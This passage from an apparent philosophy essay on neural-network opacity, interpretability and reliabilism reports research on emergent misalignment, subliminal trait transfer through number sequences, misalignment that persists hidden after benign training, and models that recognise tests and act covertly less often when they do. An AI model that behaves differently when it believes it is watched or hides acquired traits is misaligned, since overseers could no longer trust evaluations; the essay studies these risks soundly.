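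The formula is harder to apply to large networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but developers usually stop earlier, and H may then have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a small constant to the curvature. H is also far too large to store, with about 5 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 70 billion parameters, so they ignore interactions between different layers and approximate those within a layer by products of much smaller tables. Calculating ∇L for every training document would take roughly as much computation as the training itself, so they search only a selection of documents. Using such shortcuts, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2023.

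The formula includes neither the starting weights nor the order of the examples. It estimates how the finished network depends on each example, but does not reconstruct how training produced that network. Søgaard notes that two networks with different starting weights are influenced by different examples even if they see the same data in the same order.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Two discoveries from 2025 show how little someone may learn by reading the training data. The first concerns *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on replies containing code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.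 It did not occur when the code was secure, or when the researchers presented the insecure code as educational.

Someone who examined only the code therefore could not have predicted the effect, because the same flaws were harmful in one setting but not in another. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general representation of the kind of character who would write such replies. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that predicted whether a model would be misaligned.

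*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's activations before fine-tuning it. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%, but removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%. Adding the directions to the original model without any fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%. The effect of the fine-tuning data thus depended on something the model had already learned from other data.

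In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find those other data by searching a million web documents from an open collection of training text for material related to the features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. So even a correct list of the documents behind a feature may not be enough to reproduce the behaviour, because the form of the data and the state of the model also matter.

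### A preference hidden in numbers

The second discovery, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, is *subliminal learning*. A "teacher" model with some trait produces data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on them. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal or person and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out unsuitable replies from a set of 30,000, kept 10,000 and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. They trained a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction.

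In one case with Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. The effect varied widely. Ministral-8B hardly changed, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

The numbers appeared unrelated to the teacher's preference. For a teacher that preferred pandas, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its sequences from the control sequences. Given one of each, the classifier picked the teacher's sequence about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

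Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. A simplified version of their argument supposes that the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small change Δ. This changes the outputs for an input by about JΔ, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If a student starts from the same model and learns to match the teacher's outputs, its first step is

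step = ε JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is Δᵀ(ε JᵀJΔ) = ε‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student does not move away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. The argument applies only to a small step and a student trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the students in these experiments were trained only on the numbers the teacher generated.

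*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models *must* have the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They used small Pythia models, which they had fine-tuned to prefer certain animals, and counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

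| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore unnecessary, but in these models it makes the effect far stronger. In a second family, OLMo, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing neither those nor the training text. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which counts against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). (LoRA is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.)

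Part of the signal is how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, and these still produced 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. An auditor could count these frequencies, but they would not suggest a love of dogs. The student's weights can be more informative. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified the acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the data.

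### What history adds to the weights

A simple objection to including training among the relevant elements is that a finished model's computation depends only on its present weights and its input, apart from the random draw that picks each word. Søgaard points out that a network could, by luck, start with the exact weights that another network reached through training. The two would respond identically to every input, although only one had learned anything. Someone who has the weights therefore doesn't need to know the training history to predict an output.

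This is true, but nobody can run a model on every input, and its training history can suggest which ones to try. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research on misaligned models that had also been trained on harmless data, either mixed in or added afterwards. The misalignment no longer showed up in general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original harmful training. A tester who did not know about that training would have little reason to try such prompts. The result also casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restore a model's good behaviour, since general tests might miss what remains. Used this way, history is evidence about the weights, and a tester who could read the weights well enough would not need it.

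Whether training is relevant to an explanation depends on what is being explained. The present weights explain why Network A outputs 0 when both inputs are on, but not why it has a unit for "both on". Even if the second question is about the network's origin and not how it works, it matters when the aim is to justify an output, which was Humphreys's original concern. Checking the calculation cannot show that 0.44 is a good estimate for "all". Knowing that training adjusted the weights to predict the next word in a large body of real text gives the estimate some support. The lucky network would give the same 0.44 without this support.

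Developers most need to know a model's training history when they build the next model, because they cannot write down the weights they want. Tang and colleagues also gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that expressed it. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the beginning liked bears about as much as those whose documents stated it at the end, but passed on much less of it. The difference must be somewhere in the teachers' weights, but a test of their preferences would not reveal it. Until someone can find it, a developer choosing a teacher has to know what was in its training data.

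## The reliabilist view: a good record instead of internal access

Most people who rely on a computed result don't know how the system works or how developers trained it. Reliabilists hold that these people can still be justified in believing the result, as long as the process that produced it is reliable.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed the general theory, *process reliabilism*, in 1979. He held that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The believer does not have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood the eye. One success is not enough, because it could be luck. Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, in which a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next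 cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

The theory suits large computations, because nobody could check all of their steps. A record can also show whether a probability such as the 0.44 for "all" is a good estimate, which a complete check of the steps could not. Someone could collect thousands of cases in which the model gave a word a probability near 0.44 and count how often that word came next. If it came next in about 44% of them, that would be good evidence that the estimates are accurate, and collecting it would not require seeing any of the model's weights.

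### Indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result *computational reliabilism*. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence that it does:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
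- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether quite different models agree. For example, one team simulated an epidemic in Italy both person by person and as regional populations linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional one put the share of people affected 5 to 10% higher.
- *A history of successful and failed implementations.* Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have not.
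- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require someone to show that a reliable process is reliable. A researcher who trusts a verification procedure should be able to give reasons for trusting it. Otherwise, a simulation might seem reliable only because the test was unreliable, or it might depend on a random-number generator whose numbers aren't random. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

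Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types:

| Type of indicator | Example | A system that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Comparing a predicted course of disease with the records of earlier patients | Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software caused overdoses |
| Scientific practice | Building established knowledge of genes and drugs into a system that searches for treatments | A network that classified faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" |
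| Social assessment | Doctors' debate over baricitinib, a drug that the system BenevolentAI proposed for Covid-19 | NarxCare, which wrongly flagged a patient as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name |

He also says that reliability is a *propensity*, not just a track record. A reliable system would usually give good results across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet come up.

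The face classifier shows why Durán wants more than accuracy. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network to distinguish criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs, and it was correct about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the system or its testing connected facial features with any research on crime. He thinks knowing the network's inner workings would not have justified its results either, though he concedes in a footnote that an explanation of which features it used might have provided reasons for or against them.

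Some of Durán's indicators require someone to look inside the algorithm, even though he calls his theory external to it. Formal verification is a proof about the program itself, and he also counts the choice of architecture and the treatment of kludges as evidence. Under his theory, then, the user of a system does not need internal access, but an engineer often must have had it.

### Rare errors and Ariane 5

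Humphreys had suggested that something would have to replace transparency, but he later argued against reliabilism for neural networks. In a 2020 talk that Durán reports, he described *statistically insignificant but serious errors*, which are too rare to noticeably lower a system's success rate but serious enough to destroy trust in it. Suppose a system that identifies suspects from photographs is right 99,999 times and then places an innocent person at a murder scene. Its success rate is still 99.999%, but Humphreys thinks we should no longer call it reliable.

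A reliabilist might answer that the seriousness of an error should affect what we do with a result, not whether we are justified in believing it. A court could demand more evidence than someone organizing a photo album, even if both trusted the same system equally. But Humphreys also has in mind errors that cast doubt on a source's basic competence. A doctor who mistakes a kidney for a lung even once gives her patients strong reason to doubt her other diagnoses.

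Test records are also poor at ruling out rare errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a serious error show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in a thousand. A chatbot with that record could still make almost a thousand serious errors a day if it answers a million questions daily.

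Durán's main example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. The software in its guidance system had failed to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, because the number was above 32,767, the largest value the 16-bit format can hold. Engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked.

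Durán considers the software reliable because of its record, which he says includes the tests for Ariane 5. But the official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance system on Ariane 5's trajectory, which differed from Ariane 4's. On that trajectory, the software would presumably have failed on every flight. The error was rare only relative to Ariane 4's record, so the case is less about rare errors than about applying a record outside the conditions that produced it. Durán's later idea of reliability as a propensity handles this well, since the software had no propensity to work on Ariane 5, but that is difficult to know before launch.

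Durán's defence against Humphreys has four parts:

- If a serious error was random, such as one caused by a flipped bit, it was bad luck and trust can continue. To find out, one runs the algorithm again under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same error, the fault is probably systematic.
- If conditions have changed, one should suspend trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. A face-recognition system that worked well before the pandemic may fail on people in masks.
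- If a better indicator becomes available and undermines the current one, one has to accept it. For the face classifier, research on the causes of crime should replace accuracy on photographs.
- If an indicator was missing altogether, as with NarxCare, the relevant community has to examine the critical results and can overrule the other indicators.

Rerunning a language model does not separate luck from fault in this way. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a dangerous answer to a certain question. If it gives that answer once, there is only about a 0.2% chance that at least one of two reruns will repeat it, so the answer would be classed as bad luck. But the one-in-a-thousand chance is a stable feature of the model, and if a million people asked the question, about a thousand would get a dangerous answer.

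A reviewer pointed out to Durán that nobody can rerun a rocket launch. He replied that Ariane 5 is a case where a better indicator should replace the current one, and that the better indicator would have covered whether the guidance system could handle 64-bit numbers. But that is a fact about an internal element. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a system measures the distance between nose and mouth can predict that masks will cause trouble, while anyone else has to test it on people in masks or wait for complaints.

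So Durán's defence brings back internal knowledge as a way to find a system's limits before it fails, but does not require it for believing each result. He can add that internal access does not guarantee that errors will be found, because the Ariane engineers had the code and still missed the error. He says that rare errors are a problem for every theory of justification. But often nobody understands a large learned model well enough to determine its limits, as somebody usually does with ordinary software.

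Durán also suspects Humphreys of expecting more certainty than any theory can give. Baricitinib relieved Covid-19 symptoms, but it can make people with weak immune systems more vulnerable to other viruses. Durán thinks this risk is no reason to distrust BenevolentAI for other patients. That seems right, but doctors could limit their trust this precisely only because they understood how the drug affects the immune system.

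### Networks that only suggest hypotheses

A network's record matters less when scientists do not accept claims on the basis of its output alone. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) centers on the distinction between coming up with a claim and justifying it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, provided she then tests it. Similarly, scientists can use an opaque network to decide where to look, and its opacity does no harm if the evidence for the eventual claim comes from elsewhere.

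In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic number called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured how much each input affected its accuracy and found that three mattered most. From these they defined a new quantity, the knot's slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. Specially constructed knots provided counterexamples to the first version of the conjecture, but the mathematicians proved a revised one. The proof does not mention the network, so anyone who can follow it is justified in believing the theorem.

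Duede argues that measuring the inputs' importance did not amount to looking inside the system, because the inputs were never hidden and the mathematicians could instead have tried different combinations of inputs and compared the results.

In his other case, geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, the network gave the first a higher score about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. The researchers then looked for known physical quantities that followed the same pattern as the network's predictions, and found three that accounted for nearly all of the variation in those predictions. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in 2019 that a model with two adjustable numbers predicted aftershocks as well as the network. This supports Duede's point that the improved theory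 does not depend on the network, but it also suggests that a simpler and more transparent method could have led to that theory.

Duede's argument does not cover networks whose outputs are themselves the findings, such as a predicted protein structure or a diagnosis. He thinks justifying those findings requires knowledge of the network's internal logic, and he doubts that anyone has yet provided a satisfactory alternative. Durán believes computational reliabilism is that alternative.

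Doboszewski and Elder defend a position between the two in their work on black holes. Astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse them. Their 2025 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2021, and planned telescopes will make the backlog worse. Neural networks could speed up the analysis, and Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can trust them wherever other methods provide independent checks. In those cases, they see little need to make the networks explainable. They worry more about the opaque plasma simulations on which such networks may depend, because a network trained on these simulations could reliably reproduce their mistakes.

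### Instruments and experts

People trust thermometers and doctors without understanding what goes on inside either. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) compares this trust with trust in neural networks. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but argues that a record of past success is not enough by itself and that none of the familiar reasons for trust supplies the missing justification.

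A good record is not enough because networks that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. Networks A and B, for example, agree whenever each input is 0 or 1, but if both inputs are 0.5, Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0. We could not use a perfect record on the four original inputs to predict which answer we would get. Duede adds that unusual events are much more common in some real data than in a bell curve, so even a large test may miss many of them.

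He distinguishes instruments that rely on a physical process from those that rely on a procedure people designed. In a Geiger counter, for example, a radioactive particle sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas, which produces a charge that the device detects. People can trust such an instrument without understanding it because a physical process connects its readings with the world. Seventeenth-century astronomers trusted telescopes in this way before anyone could fully explain how lenses work. Trust in a designed procedure, such as a computer simulation, depends on knowing the principles behind it and when they apply. A neural network has no direct physical connection with what it describes, and nobody designed the procedure it learned or knows the principles behind it.

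Trust in experts depends on reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician says she has proved it, but the mathematician's reputation is only indirect evidence. The physicist's trust is sound only if there is a proof that somebody can check. Even if a network has something like reasons for its outputs, nobody can check them as they could check a proof.

The comparison with physical instruments is less clear-cut than Duede suggests. A trained network's weights stay fixed, so its computation is as constant as the expansion of mercury. The more important difference is in the inputs. Temperature varies along a single scale, so a thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 30 degrees is almost certainly accurate at 25. Questions to a language model have no such order, so a model that answers two of them correctly may still get a third wrong, even if it seems to lie between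 them.

His comparison with designed instruments may also become less of an obstacle. When he wrote, most methods for explaining networks described only how they responded to particular inputs. Researchers have since worked out almost the whole procedure that some small networks use to add numbers as on a clock, including which sums they handle less well. Someone could trust such a network for the same reasons that justify trusting a simulation. But researchers understand only fragments of the procedures that large language models use.

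### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists often want to understand something, not just to have justified beliefs about it. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that opacity is a smaller obstacle to this than people assume. She means understanding the world with the help of a model, for instance why some moles are dangerous, rather than understanding the model itself. She thinks the main limit on such understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model with the thing it is about.

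She compares networks that classify photographs of skin with a network that its developers claimed could detect people's sexual orientation from their faces. Both are opaque, but dermatologists have a great deal of independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is connected with cancer, while there is little evidence connecting the shape of a face with sexual orientation. The skin networks can therefore contribute to understanding, but the face network cannot until someone establishes the link. She grants that people need at least a general idea of what a model does.

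Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this depends on what understanding means. If it only means grasping something about a phenomenon, Sullivan is right, but her claim is modest. If it means being able to explain the phenomenon, not understanding the network is a serious limitation. A dermatologist may learn from a reliable network that a mole is dangerous, but she cannot explain why without knowing which features the network used or how they relate to the disease.

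Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about explanation, since the evidence Sullivan asks for is hard to collect without knowing what a network has learned. Suppose a network for diagnosing skin cancer became better than any dermatologist because it had learned to detect a new warning sign. The established evidence about moles would not cover this sign, and researchers could not look for new evidence until they knew what the sign was. They might identify it by altering photographs and observing how the network's output changed, or by examining the network's features. Sullivan is right that identifying the sign would not be enough, because researchers would still need to study patients to find out whether it was related to cancer.

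### The test record of a language model

Developers and regulators judge language models largely by their results in tests. Good results support trust only if the model behaves the same way in use. It might behave differently because users ask different questions from those in the tests, just as Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4.

Even a test with realistic questions can mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and to reduce their emissions only then, so their low emissions in the laboratory were no evidence of low emissions on the road. Language models can behave differently under test without being programmed to. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested, and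 were less likely to act covertly when they did. In the later experiments with the Jacobian lens, words such as "fake" turned up inside a model during safety tests, which suggests that a model may register a test without mentioning it in its output.

This is a more serious problem for reliabilists than a shortage of tests, because more tests of the same kind would only lengthen a misleading record. They can reply that systems should be observed in normal use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, not by reading the software. Developers could check a random sample of a model's ordinary conversations, in which nothing distinguishes the checked replies from the rest.

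Checks of this kind work well for errors that are frequent and easy to recognise. But unlike an exhaust meter, which gives a clear reading, a reviewer may not notice that a plausible answer is wrong. A random sample will also probably miss a one-in-a-million action, and if that action is seriously harmful, the record from normal use will show it only after the damage is done.

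## Whether a network has one correct set of elements

Someone worried about rare, harmful actions that no test record would show has a reason to look inside a model, but she has to know which elements to look for. Some interpretability researchers take the realist view that there is one correct way to divide a network into elements, whatever anyone wants to know about it. Williams and colleagues quote Bereska and Gavves, who describe much of the field as a search for "the true, disentangled features", and Sharkey and colleagues, who write of "carving neural networks at their joints".

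Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one correct set of elements. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and a part that looks simple at one level, such as a firing neuron, has its own mechanism at the level below. None of these levels is more real than the others. They therefore think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. For example, larger autoencoders split broad features into narrower ones. This is a problem only if there is a single correct decomposition, though many researchers see it as a problem.

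Realists can accept that there are many levels, and Zednik's pluralism about different kinds of description is also compatible with their view. The dispute is harder to resolve when two accounts describe the same part at the same level. If one person thinks a unit holds a count and another thinks it holds a yes or a no, it seems that at least one of them must be wrong.

### Two readings of Network A

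Network A, whose output is h1 − 2·h2, allows exactly this disagreement. The count algorithm and its rival both read h2 as "both on", but h1 stands for the number of active inputs on the count reading and for "at least one is on" on the rival, at-least-one reading. Swapping h2 between runs already counted against the at-least-one reading, but swapping h1 is a more direct test because the readings disagree about h1. In these two swaps, the base input supplies h2 and the source input supplies h1:

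| Base | Source | h1, h2 after the swap | Network A's output | Count reading | At-least-one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The base and the source each have at least one input on, so on the at-least-one reading the output should stay at 1 in the first row and at 0 in the second after the swap. Instead it rises to 2 in the first row and falls to −1 in the second, as the count reading predicts.

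But as with the swaps of h2, the at-least-one reading passes every test if the researcher rounds the outputs at 0.5, which is reasonable for a network whose task is to answer yes or no. The 2 then counts as "on" and the −1 as "off", as both readings predict. Researchers who test language models usually round in a similar way, by checking whether the model's most likely word matches the algorithm's answer and ignoring the exact probabilities.

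A realist can reply that the count reading is still the correct one. The number of inputs that are on determines both whether at least one is on and what the rounded output is, but the at-least-one reading doesn't determine the exact outputs. The at-least-one reading is therefore a coarse summary of the count reading, not a competitor to it. This reply seems right for Network A, but it works only because one reading can be derived from the other.

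In larger networks, there may be many readings that nobody can rank like this. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, the same function as Network A. It was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways:

- They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.
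- They took two algorithms for exclusive or and looked for groups of units that could hold each algorithm's variables. Judged by interchange interventions, 159 placements were perfect, and both algorithms had some.

In repeats of the experiment with other small networks, no network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. Enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Teaching a network several logic gates at once reduced that number, at least up to four gates. This gives realists some hope for language models, which must do many things with the same weights.

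These totals overstate the disagreement. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. A network may also contain several circuits that produce the same answer, and a correct description would then include them all. The conflict is more serious when a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations.

Even then, the number of readings depends on what the researchers allow a unit to mean. Méloux and colleagues allowed only two values per unit. In Network A, h1 can be 0, 1 or 2, so a single cut between "low" and "high" can fall in two places. A cut between 0 and 1 gives "at least one on". A cut between 1 and 2 gives "both on", but then h1 and h2 would mean the same thing and nothing would distinguish one active input from none. With one cut per unit, Network A therefore has exactly one reading, the at-least-one reading, which the exact outputs contradict.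 The search would exclude the count, because a count needs three values. Finding a single reading therefore does not show that it is correct.

### A chip with a known design

Researchers may fail to find one correct set of elements because their methods are inadequate. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system whose design was already known, a processor from the Atari Video Game System. Engineers describe it as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Its parts include registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which contains adders. The adders are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors.

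Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip through a simulation that reproduced all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some removals stopped only one game. Those transistors help to carry out some simple operation, such as addition, that one game needed and the others did not, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods revealed some structure in the data but did not lead to the description of the chip that students of electrical engineering learn.

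This tested older methods, and removing a part is a cruder test than an interchange intervention. Jonas and Kording also thought removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game.

Their result mainly helps realists about elements, because it shows that researchers can fail to find a design that is really there. But nobody doubts the engineers' description of the chip because they built the chip from it, whereas a language model isn't built from a description of its elements. Even the engineers' description has several levels, from registers down to transistors, and Williams and colleagues could point out that an engineer chooses among them according to the fault she wants to repair.

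### Preferring the simplest account

Realists could try to narrow down the candidates by preferring simple accounts to complicated ones. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved for interchange interventions. A variable of an algorithm may not correspond to any single unit, so researchers use a *map* that translates a layer's activations into variables and back again. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map may be as complicated as one likes. They made five assumptions:

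- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some set of activations that would lead to any given output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task passes the test on every such network. Roughly, this is because a layer that has lost no information about the input still determines it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute any variable from it, and construct new activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

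The theorem does not cover Network A, whose hidden units have the same activations for the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0. No map, however complicated, could recover Network B's variable "only the first is on" from those activations. Realists can therefore say that some readings of a network are wrong because the network discards the information they require. But Sutter and colleagues also show that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly discards no information, if one ignores rounding errors.

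They tested the idea on Pythia language models with sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm had a single internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With complicated maps, the algorithm passed 100% of the tests even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their success during training roughly followed the model's success at the task.

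That pattern suggests that restricting the maps to linear ones identifies something real. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and they cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss those concepts. Another safeguard is to test a map on new cases. The complicated map did badly when the test sentences contained only names absent from its training data. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable.

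Simplicity is a less reliable guide than these results suggest, because it can be measured in several ways. In Network A, the at-least-one reading is simpler if we count the values each variable can take, but it does not match the exact outputs. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also question rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

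A preference for few active features can make an autoencoder learn combinations instead of the basic features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one can learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose that the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles. To rebuild the activations for a blue square, the small autoencoder needs two feature values of 1, totalling 2, while the larger one needs a single "blue square" value of √2, or about 1.41. With a λ of 0.1, the sparsity penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.14. Training therefore favours the "blue square" feature, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

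Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a first. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts do not fully replace the features.

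To settle the question by simplicity, realists would have to justify one measure of simplicity independently of the answer it favours. They would also have to show that trained networks tend to be simple by that measure. The success of linear maps is some evidence for this, but only for the variables and models that researchers have tried.

### Features that recur

If a network has one correct set of features, independent attempts to find them should agree. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder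 generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been incomplete. But the larger autoencoders contained combinations like the one for Einstein, so no size gave a set that was both complete and atomic.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest that researchers either look for other methods or choose a size that suits the task, which is close to what Williams and colleagues recommend.

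A fairer test might keep the number of features fixed and vary only the random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders this way on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose direction was within about 46 degrees of it. This is a strict standard in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.

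About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Leaving the stable features out of the reconstructed activations harmed the model's predictions much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to superficial things like punctuation or fragments of words.

Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues call this region a reproducible subspace. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field with different coordinates if one measured north and east and the other measured north-east and north-west. When this happens in a network, the element worth naming may be the whole subspace rather than any direction in it.

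An experiment with artificial data complicates this conclusion. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but were much worse at recovering the 20 individually. Yet those 20 were real in the sense that the researchers had used them to generate the data. So a feature that fails to recur may be an arbitrary choice of axis, or it may be a true feature that autoencoders cannot pick out. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

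A feature's recurrence across training runs is still useful evidence that it is real. When autoencoders were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. A convincing description is therefore weaker evidence than recurrence.

But autoencoders can also agree because they share a bias. If the sparsity penalty favours "blue square", all 96 autoencoders may find it. Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Those in the main experiment kept only the 64 highest feature values for each token. An older type penalises the sum of the feature values instead. At a similar level of sparsity, 81% of its features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, although its reconstructions were less accurate. Realists would therefore have to show that the same elements recur when researchers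 change the method, the number of features and the data.

The claim that a network has one correct set of elements doesn't require separately trained networks to contain the same elements. Networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, can learn quite different algorithms, and each network could still have its own correct description.

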